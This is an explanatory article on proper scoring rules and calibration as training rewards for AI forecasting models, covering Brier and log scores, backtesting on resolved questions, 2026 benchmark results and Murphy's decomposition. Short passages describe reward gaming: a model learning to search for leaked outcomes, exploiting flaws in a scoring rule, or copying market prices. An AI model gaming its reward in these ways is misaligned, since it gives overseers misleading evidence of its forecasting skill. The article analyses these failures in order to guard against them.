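# Proper scoring rules and calibration as training targets for AI forecasters

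## Probability forecasts and how language models are trained to make them

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a company goes bankrupt this year. A single outcome seldom shows whether such a forecast was right, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Statisticians therefore grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a function that assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. The two most common are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are strictly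 proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

Since 2025 researchers have also used these rules to train large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model states a probability, and once the outcome is known, the score becomes a reward that shapes the model's later answers. A model can increase its reward by getting better at judging what is likely to happen. It can also do so by adjusting its numbers without learning more about any particular event, for instance by saying 80% instead of 95% where it has tended to be overconfident. A higher reward therefore doesn't by itself show what the model learned.

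### One question, from wording to score

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes time-series forecasting, which typically extends a series of past numbers, from judgmental forecasting, which covers questions such as who will win the US presidency in 2028. Judgmental questions need exact wording. In early 2026 Metaculus, an online platform that runs forecasting tournaments, asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1 (the registration statement for a public share offering) with the US securities regulator before 15 March. The question specifies the document, the agency and the date, so two people who disagree about OpenAI's prospects should still agree on the answer once the date has passed.

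*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the forecasting task formally. A question specifies a target Z, which will turn out to be 1 or 0, and a date on which it resolves. The forecaster reports the probability that Z = 1 given its information set, which is everything available strictly before the forecast date.

A language model receives its information set as text. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots contains the question, some background, the resolution criteria with their fine print, a news summary and today's date. The model must write down how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes", and then give a single percentage. Researchers call the text a model writes before its final answer its chain of thought.

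A Metaculus question about how well AI bots would place in a Quarterly Cup, one of the platform's regular tournaments, illustrates the rest of the sequence. At the time of the forecast, two of the bots ranked 277th and 299th. The platform's professional forecasters, called Pros, expected the bots to keep those ranks and put the chance of "yes" at 0.7%. A group of AI forecasters put it at 81%, and the question resolved "yes".

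The Pros' Brier score was (0.007 − 1)², or about 0.986, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The AI forecasters scored (0.81 − 1)², or about 0.036. On the log score, where 0 is perfect, the Pros scored −4.96 and the AI forecasters −0.21. If the question had resolved "no", the Pros would have had a nearly perfect Brier score and the AI forecasters a poor one, 0.656.

Metaculus's post-mortem makes the result look less impressive for the AI forecasters. The Pros had relied too heavily on the early ranks, while the AI forecasters had failed to find the ranks at all and were simply optimistic about AI progress. The side with the worse evidence therefore got the better score. This can happen even when the scoring is correct, because one outcome carries very little information about a forecaster's skill. Only an average over many questions begins to measure it.

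An average score needs something to compare it with, and the usual starting point is the base rate, the share of questions in a set that resolve "yes". If 70 questions out of 200 resolve "yes", the base rate is 35%. A forecaster that gives every question 35% gets an average Brier score of 0.2275, slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. If only 20 of the 200 resolve "yes", giving every question 10% scores 0.09, which would look excellent to anyone who didn't know how few of the questions had resolved "yes". Percentages of correct answers have the same weakness. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters also speak of historical base rates, meaning how often events of some kind have happened in the past. A forecaster can use these as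 evidence beforehand, but nobody knows the base rate of a set of open questions until they resolve.

### From a grade to a reward

Most uses of scoring rules evaluate a forecaster without changing it. For example, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark, or standard test, that ranks language models by their average Brier score. Scoring rules can also be used to train a model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the negative Brier score as a reward during training, because training maximises rewards and lower Brier scores are better, and then evaluates the finished model with the ordinary Brier score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains a forecasting model, uses the negative Brier score as its reward too. Flaws in the scoring matter more in training than in a benchmark because the model keeps adjusting to whatever increases its reward, even when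 that is a flaw in the scoring.

Language models are trained to make forecasts by reinforcement learning. A language model uses a very large set of numerical weights to turn a text into probabilities for the next fragment of text. It samples from those probabilities, so the same question asked twice can lead to different reasoning and a different final number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the general set-up, in which the model receives a prompt and writes an output, perhaps after a chain of reasoning, and a reward function compares that output with the truth. Training changes the weights to raise the average reward. For problems with a checkable answer, such as those in mathematics, the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 60% cannot be marked simply correct or incorrect, so trainers use a scoring rule instead.

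Suppose a model is asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and the bank does cut them. The trainer samples four answers from the model. Each answer, with its reasoning and final probability, is called a rollout, and these four give probabilities of 20%, 45%, 60% and 85%. Their rewards under the negative Brier score are −0.64, −0.30, −0.16 and −0.02, with an average of −0.28. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the 60% and 85% rollouts, which scored above the average, become more likely and the other two less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm that compares rollouts on the same question in this way. The trainer repeats this procedure on many more questions.

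The reward depends only on the final number, but training makes the whole rollout more or less likely. If the 85% rollout got there by a muddled argument, that argument becomes more likely too. A single outcome also always gives the highest reward to the most extreme forecast in its direction. Because the bank did cut rates, a rollout at 99% would have earned more than the one at 85%, even if 60% was the most sensible reading of the evidence. Only other questions can correct this, because some cases with similar evidence will resolve "no", and confident rollouts lose heavily on those. Honest reporting is guaranteed to give the best score only in expectation, so training can encourage it, at best, over many questions whose individual rewards are misleading.

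### Past events as training data

All of this requires questions with known outcomes, which accumulate slowly. Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, so a model cannot learn from the result before then.

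Trainers therefore use events that have already resolved. They take a question that closed, say, last year, choose a forecast date before the answer came out, and collect only evidence that was available by then. They give the model that evidence and the old date, and it forecasts as though the outcome were still unknown. Trainers can then calculate the reward immediately because they already know the outcome. For the Quarterly Cup question, the evidence would include the leaderboard with the bots at 277th and 299th, but not the final standings. Developers can also use past questions without changing a model's weights, and can repeat a question because the model, unlike a human forecaster, doesn't remember the outcome from earlier attempts. According to the Hindustan Times, forecasting startups give their bots snapshots of old data and rerun the same questions with different instructions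 to see which changes would have improved the forecast.

The method depends on hiding later evidence from the model, which is difficult. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leak. Feature leakage occurs when the material supplied to the model contains information from after the forecast date. For example, a web page that has since been updated can contain the answer but still show its old date. Parametric leakage occurs when the outcome was already in the model's original training text, so the model may reproduce it rather than forecast it. Filtering articles by date does not prevent parametric leakage, so trainers also need to use events that took place after the original training text ends.

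Either leak makes the forecaster look better on a test than it is. Leaks do more damage in training. If the model happens to find the outcome during a rollout and reports 99%, it gets almost the maximum reward, so it learns to look for the answer, a skill that is useless when the event hasn't happened yet.

Leaks are also a reason to discount some of the bolder claims about AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming to beat top human forecasters rely on already-resolved questions, that many of these papers admit to leaks, and that their results are not conclusive. Live tests avoid leaks because they ask for probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out about the benchmark ForecastBench. Most training has to use questions that have already resolved, so a trained forecaster's results on live questions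 deserve more weight than its results on old ones.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast live questions almost as well as "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

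The main evidence of parity with this group is *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Values this high mean that the data do not rule out equal accuracy, but they do not prove it either, so the institute is right to say "likely".

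The human forecasts are the weaker part of the comparison because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated statistically since then. The institute says this method grows less reliable with time. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

The institute and Good Judgment also disagree about what ForecastBench's questions measure. ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from databases of economic, financial and other figures, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers the market questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often concern novel, one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions, a first for any AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that anyone with a sports database can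 research some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. It adds that the leading systems may be repeating market prices instead of forecasting independently. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an obvious interest in the dispute. The worry about copying is still serious, because a system could score well by passing on a market price, which is already somebody else's forecast.

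Tournament results also support this. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. It also noted that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the Cup covers only about the next four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches but accepts that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

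Metaculus stages a stricter contest in its FutureEval series, where a team of ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. A gap that small is statistically indistinguishable from none. The earlier seasons show how quickly it closed (zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the Pros did better):

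| Season | Bot team's score per question | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Individual Pros still do well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots for a team also matters a good deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

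In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further than these figures, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The claim that they equal top humans is easier to defend than the claim that they beat them. He is more cautious about conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at those.

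This success provides little evidence about training on a scoring rule, because many of the leading systems are general-purpose models inside a scaffold, a research program that breaks up the question, runs searches and combines several forecasts. Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring FutureEval bot tournament, runs several news and search services in parallel and uses commercial models to forecast. Metaculus repeats that description without endorsing any part of it as the cause of the win. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the summer Cup, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Some developers train their own models. Torchcast,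 whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, told the institute that it combines its own models with commercial ones, but the institute does not state in its account what reward, if any, Torchcast used to train them.

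## What the log score and the Brier score reward

The Brier score was designed to stop weather forecasters from gaming their grades. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their grade than to work out the weather, so they may forecast something they don't expect. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed having forecasters state probabilities and grading those with a formula that gives them no expected gain from misreporting. A scoring rule used to train a language model needs the same protection against misreporting.

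### The formulas

In symbols, with q for the reported probability of "yes" and y for the outcome (1 or 0), the two scores are:

- Brier score: (q − y)²
- Log score: ln q if the answer is "yes", and ln(1 − q) if it is "no"

Lower is better for the Brier score and higher is better for the log score, which makes them awkward to compare. Reversing the sign of the log score makes lower better for both. A report of 80% for something that happens then has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that researchers use both directions. The choice of direction doesn't change which report is best, and neither does multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome.

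Some questions have more than two possible answers. A central bank might cut interest rates, hold them or raise them, and a forecaster then gives each outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The log score is still the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes, including those that did not happen:

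- Brier score: (q₁ − y₁)² + (q₂ − y₂)² + … + (qₘ − yₘ)², where y is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest
- Log score: ln qᵢ, where i is the outcome that happened

This sum is Brier's original formula, and it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question it counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so it gives double the modern yes/no score. Brier's example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain, which together score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44. On the modern scale those three scores are 0.095, 0.21 and 0.22, so comparing scores across papers requires knowing which version each paper uses.

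With three or more outcomes, the two scores can rank forecasts of the same event differently. Suppose the bank cuts rates. One forecaster had given 50% to a cut and 25% each to a hold and a rise. Another had given 52% to a cut, 48% to a hold and nothing to a rise. The second forecaster put more probability on what happened and gets the better log score, −0.65 against −0.69. But the first forecaster gets the better Brier score (in its original form, where lower is better), 0.375 against 0.461, because the Brier score also penalises the second forecaster for putting so much probability on a hold.

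### Why honest reports have the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The forecaster can calculate the expected score of any report by averaging its scores over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, q = p, and strictly proper if every dishonest report has a worse one. The idea goes back at least to Good's 1952 paper, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit its first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

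For the Brier score, the forecaster expects a cost of (1 − q)² with probability p and a cost of q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. This proves that the Brier score is strictly proper, and (q − p)² is the exact expected loss added by misreporting. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% expects to lose an extra 0.2², or 0.04.

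For the log score, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is:

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above. The expected score rises until q = p and falls afterwards, so the honest report is again the only one that maximizes it.

Both proofs extend to several outcomes. Misreporting raises the expected Brier penalty by the sum of (qⱼ − pⱼ)² over all outcomes, which is zero only if every qⱼ equals pⱼ. It raises the expected log penalty by the sum of pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This sum can't be negative, because ln x never exceeds x − 1, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

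### Rules that invite other reports

Replacing the squared error with the absolute difference between q and y produces a loss that is not a proper scoring rule, an example that *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) gives. The expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For a forecaster who believes 70%, this is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises, so the forecaster should report 100%. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who believes 30% should report 0%, and only a belief of exactly 50% makes every report equally good.

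Another simple rule gives one point for a report on the right side of 50%. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects 0.7 points from reporting 51%, 70% or 99%, and only 0.3 from any report below 50%. The rule is proper, since no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and both Gneiting and Raftery and Buja and colleagues classify it that way. But it isn't strictly proper, and for eliciting probabilities that is nearly as bad as being improper, because the forecaster has no incentive to report 70% rather than 99%.

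Here are the expected costs for a forecaster who believes 70%, counting a report on the wrong side of 50% as a cost of 1:

| Report | Brier | Log | Absolute error | Wrong side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Adjusting a proper rule for a sensible purpose can also make it improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which compares a forecaster's score with that of a simple reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

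In a skill score for a single forecast, dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the reference's can reward misreporting. Suppose rain falls on 10% of days, so the reference forecast is 10%, and today a forecaster believes the chance is 20%. If it stays dry, the reference's Brier score is 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's score by 100. If it rains, the reference's score is 0.81, and the multiplier is about 1.2. Because the same error is penalized far more on a dry day, the forecaster gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.3% instead of 20%. The problem fades when an office averages over many independent forecasts before dividing, because the reference's average then hardly depends on any one day. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it would avoid the problem, since that only adds an amount the forecaster cannot influence.

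### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, and a theorem describes them all. McCarthy stated a version of it in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage stated another in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved it for almost any kind of forecast, including those with infinitely many possible outcomes. The proof for yes/no forecasts takes only a little calculus.

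Treat scores as rewards, and let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports it honestly. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards like a bowl, and strictly convex if it has no straight stretches. According to the theorem, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it has the form below for some strictly convex G, where G′ is the slope of G:

- Score if "yes": G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
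- Score if "no": G(q) − qG′(q)

(The theorem has one technical condition, which allows an infinite penalty only for an outcome that the forecaster called impossible.)

If a forecaster believes p and reports q, weighting the two expressions above by p and 1 − p gives an expected score of G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height, at p, of the tangent to G at q. Because G is strictly convex, it lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact. The expected score is therefore below G(p), the expected score for reporting p, unless q = p.

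Conversely, if honesty is always best, G must be convex. Under any scoring rule, the expected score of a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's belief. When honesty is always best, G(p) is the height of the highest line at each p, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex.

For the negative Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). Its slope is 2p − 1, and substituting both into the formulas gives −(1 − q)² for "yes" and −q² for "no". For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For the rule that gives one point for the right side of 50%, G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p. Its graph is a V, which is convex but has straight arms, so all reports on the same side of 50% tie. Other strictly convex functions give other strictly proper rules. For example, √(p² + (1 − p)²) produces the spherical score, which *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape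 LLM Forecasting* also includes among its training rewards.

Strictly proper scoring rules reward useful information as well as honesty, which matters for training. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a set of days, and it rains on 70% of them. Radar images would let the forecaster split the days into two equal groups, with rain on 90% of one and 50% of the other. Honest forecasts for each group would lower the average Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.17 and the average log loss from 0.61 to 0.51. Such information improves the average under any strictly proper rule because an honest forecaster's expected score (the negative of the expected loss) is a strictly convex function of the probability. Its average at 90% and 50% is therefore higher than its value at 70%.

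### Which probabilities matter most

Every strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize different errors. In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish showed how to describe those differences in terms of the decisions people make based on a forecast, and Buja and colleagues built on his result.

A town that can rent flood barriers for £10,000 to prevent £100,000 of flood damage should do so if the chance of a flood is above 10%. The only thing that matters to this town is whether the forecast is above or below 10%. If the forecast is 5% and a flood comes, the town loses £90,000 more than it had to. If the forecast is 20% and no flood comes, it wastes £10,000. In general, for someone who acts when the probability is above c, the avoidable losses from a missed event and a false alarm are in the ratio 1 − c to c.

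Suppose many people with different thresholds act on the same forecast, and we add up their avoidable losses. Buja and colleagues show that every proper score for a yes/no question is such a total. The rules differ only in the weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

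If the event happens after a report of q, each person with a threshold c above q loses 1 − c. With a constant weight of 2, adding up 2(1 − c) from q to 1 gives (1 − q)², the Brier score. With the log score's weight, the factor 1 − c cancels, and adding up 1/c from q to 1 gives −ln q. The weight at each point equals the second derivative of the convex function G, which measures how sharply G curves there.

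On this scale, the log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. The Brier score's weight is 2 at every threshold. Buja and colleagues conclude that the log score relies heavily on extreme probabilities, which statisticians had already found to be a problem when fitting simple models. The loss behind boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, has weights that grow even faster as the threshold approaches 0% or 100%. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting succeeds despite its loss function.

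A rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. The rule that gives a point for being on the right side of 50% puts all its weight on that single threshold, so it scores reports of 60% and 90% the same. If the people who use the forecasts mostly use a threshold of around 25% to decide whether to act, a designer can put most of a rule's weight near 25% and keep it strictly proper. Buja and colleagues expect this tailoring to help most with models too simple to get all the probabilities right, and much less with flexible ones. This makes sense because a forecaster that could report every probability correctly would be optimal under all proper rules, so the weights matter only when it has to accept errors somewhere.

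### The case for each score

The contrast is clearest when a confident forecast fails. These are the costs of various reports for an event that did not happen:

| Report | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 99.99% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

When a forecast is wrong, each additional nine of confidence, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds about 2.3 to the log penalty. The Brier penalty is already near its maximum at 99%, so further overconfidence adds very little to it.

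Supporters of the log score can argue that a scoring rule should heavily penalize errors about small probabilities. A 1% chance of a reactor accident calls for very different precautions from a 0.01% chance, so a forecaster who confuses them has made a serious mistake. If the true chance is 1%, reporting 0.01% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty. Reporting 60% for an event with a 50% chance adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. Under the log score, the error about the accident is the larger one, adding 0.036 to the expected penalty compared with 0.020 for the other error.

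This example also shows why two strictly proper rules can disagree about who is the better forecaster. If one person makes only the error near zero and another makes only the error near 50%, the first will get the better Brier score and the second the better log score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements can persist even with infinite data, and they see no alternative to choosing a rule that suits the application.

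Information theory gives another argument for the log score. In that field, the negative logarithm of an event's probability measures how surprising the event is. With base 2, each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprise. An honest forecaster's expected log loss is the Shannon entropy of its forecast, the standard measure of uncertainty. Misreporting raises the expected loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Waghmare and Ziegel add that choosing a statistical model by its average log score is the same as maximum likelihood, the most popular method of estimating probabilities from data. Language models first learn to predict text this way, by reducing the log loss on each next fragment.

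The logarithm also makes the penalties for successive events add up to the penalty for the whole sequence. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning a primary and, after that, a 40% chance of winning the election, which makes the chance of winning both 20%. If the candidate wins both, the log penalties for the two separate forecasts are 0.69 and 0.92, which add up to 1.61, the same as the penalty for the single 20% forecast. The Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.36, which add up to 0.61, while the penalty for the single forecast is 0.64. The Brier score therefore depends on how the question setter divides up the questions.

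For questions with three or more outcomes, the statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability given to the true answer should count. Under that principle, the forecaster who gave 52% to a rate cut should score better than the one who gave 50%, regardless of how they divided the rest of the probability. Bernardo also showed that, under some technical conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that satisfies the principle. Gneiting and Raftery consider the principle debatable. Atmospheric scientists have wanted a score that gives some credit for near misses, so that a forecast of 19 degrees does better than a forecast of 10 when the temperature turns out to be 20. Neither the log score nor the standard Brier score gives such credit. The dispute doesn't arise on yes/no questions, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no".

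The main objection to the log score is its unbounded penalty. A forecaster who once says 100% and is wrong has an infinitely bad average, however well it does on later questions. This is arguably fair when the forecast itself was wrong, since a gambler who stakes everything on a certainty can also lose everything, and Gneiting and Raftery mention that researchers have interpreted the log score in terms of gambling returns. It is harder to defend when a question is resolved wrongly because somebody misread a news report. A forecaster who gave 99.9% to the correct answer then gets a log penalty of 6.9, as much as for ten questions answered with 50%. Its Brier penalty is about 1, as much as for four such questions. In a training set with even a few bad labels, that difference could matter a good deal.

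Developers who train on the log score usually limit it for this reason. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* restricts all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible log score is about −6.9. Reports of 0.1% and 0.001% then receive the same reward, so the rule is no longer strictly proper for a forecaster whose belief lies outside that range.

Unlike the log score, which has no upper limit, the Brier score never exceeds 1 on a yes/no question. Its expected penalty for misreporting also depends only on the distance between belief and report. Believing 50% and reporting 1% adds an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, and so does believing 1% and reporting 50%. The corresponding log penalties are 1.61 and 0.64. Savage showed that, for yes/no questions, any proper rule with this symmetry must penalize misreports in proportion to the squared difference. People who want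 a bounded, symmetric penalty therefore have good reason to use the Brier score. It also weights all decision thresholds equally, which is a reasonable default when nobody knows what decisions a forecast will serve.

The log score seems the better choice when small probabilities matter and the outcome data are reliable. The Brier score is safer when the data are likely to contain mistakes, or when most decisions depend on probabilities in the middle of the range. These arguments apply to grading forecasts, and experiments are needed to show how the scores behave as rewards for language models.

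### What propriety guarantees

Both proofs of propriety calculate expected scores using the forecaster's own belief, p, and show that no report has a better expected score than p itself. They assume that the forecaster aims only to optimize its expected score and that its report doesn't change the outcome. The second assumption can fail when people act on forecasts.

A trainer can't observe a model's beliefs and can only average rewards over what actually happened. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a version of the theorem that fits this situation. Under a strictly proper rule, of all the ways to turn an input, such as a question with its news summary, into a probability, the one with the best average score reports how often the answer is "yes" given that input. This is a useful target for training, but the result doesn't guarantee that an algorithm with limited data will reach it. The target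 also depends on the input, so if the news summaries contain nothing relevant, the best possible forecaster gives every question the base rate.

An honest report can still score badly. Suppose a forecaster believes, after a vivid dream, that a company has a 70% chance of going bankrupt, when companies in its position go bankrupt 20% of the time. Honest reports of 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.41. Reports of 30% would have averaged 0.17, so the forecaster would have done far better by lying. But it has no way of knowing that, and given its belief, it expects a report of 70% to score best. The theorem makes an honest report optimal in this sense for any belief, whether it comes from a dream or from a month spent studying the company's accounts.

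## Calibration, resolution and sharpness

A forecaster's average score reflects both how well their probabilities match the frequency of events, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and how well they tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster can have either ability without the other, and algebra can separate their contributions to the score exactly.

Four forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 30 resolve "yes". Forecaster A gives every question the base rate, 30%, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. B sorts the questions into two groups. C uses the same groups as B but states more extreme probabilities. D is as extreme as C but chooses its high-probability questions at random, so its row gives expected values.

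| Forecaster | High forecasts | Low forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% on 25 questions (20 occur) | 13.3% on 75 questions (10 occur) | 0.127 |
| C | 95% on the same 25 (20 occur) | 5% on the same 75 (10 occur) | 0.1375 |
| D | 95% on 30 random questions (9 occur) | 5% on the other 70 (21 occur) | 0.3805 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. B is perfectly calibrated because its 80% events happen 20 times out of 25 and its 13.3% events happen 10 times out of 75. C is overconfident in both directions because its 95% events happen 80% of the time and its 5% events happen 13.3% of the time. D is very poorly calibrated because events happen 30% of the time whether its forecast is 95% or 5%.

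Resolution is how far the frequencies in a forecaster's groups depart from the base rate. It depends on how the forecaster sorts the questions, not on the numbers it assigns to the groups, so B and C have the same resolution. D has none, apart from the small differences between groups that a random draw produces.

Sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1, regardless of the outcomes. A simple measure is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the forecast. It is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%, so lower means sharper. C and D both get 0.0475, and B gets 0.127. Anyone can calculate this before any question resolves, so sharpness alone can't be evidence of skill. D is as sharp as C even though D is guessing and C is a good forecaster who makes a consistent error.

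### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard way of splitting the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Put all the questions that received the same forecast into one group. Suppose group k contains nₖ of the N questions, its forecast is Pₖ, and a share fₖ of its questions resolve "yes". Those questions cost (1 − Pₖ)² each, and the others cost Pₖ² each, so the group's average Brier score is:

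fₖ(1 − Pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)Pₖ² = (Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

This is the same identity that proves the Brier score proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. The first term on the right is the penalty for giving the group a forecast that differs from its observed frequency. The second is the penalty that remains even when the two match, because the group mixes events that happened with events that didn't.

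To get the overall score, average both terms over the groups, weighting each group by its share of the questions, nₖ/N. The second term then splits further. Call the base rate ō. The weighted average of the fₖ is ō, so the weighted average of their squares exceeds ō² by exactly their variance. It follows that:

Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)²

Putting the pieces together gives Murphy's result:

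Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability: Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²
- Resolution: Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)²
- Uncertainty: ō(1 − ō)

The first term, reliability, has a misleading name because it measures how far a forecaster falls short of being reliable. A low value is therefore good, and zero is perfect. High resolution is good, so the formula subtracts it.

B's resolution is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.133 − 0.3)², or 0.083. Here are all the terms:

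| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.083 | 0.21 | 0.127 |
| C | 0.011 | 0.083 | 0.21 | 0.1375 |
| D | 0.171 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.3805 |

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it equals the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of the questions resolve "yes". B's score of 0.127 is good here but would be poor on a set with a base rate of 10%, where uncertainty is 0.09.

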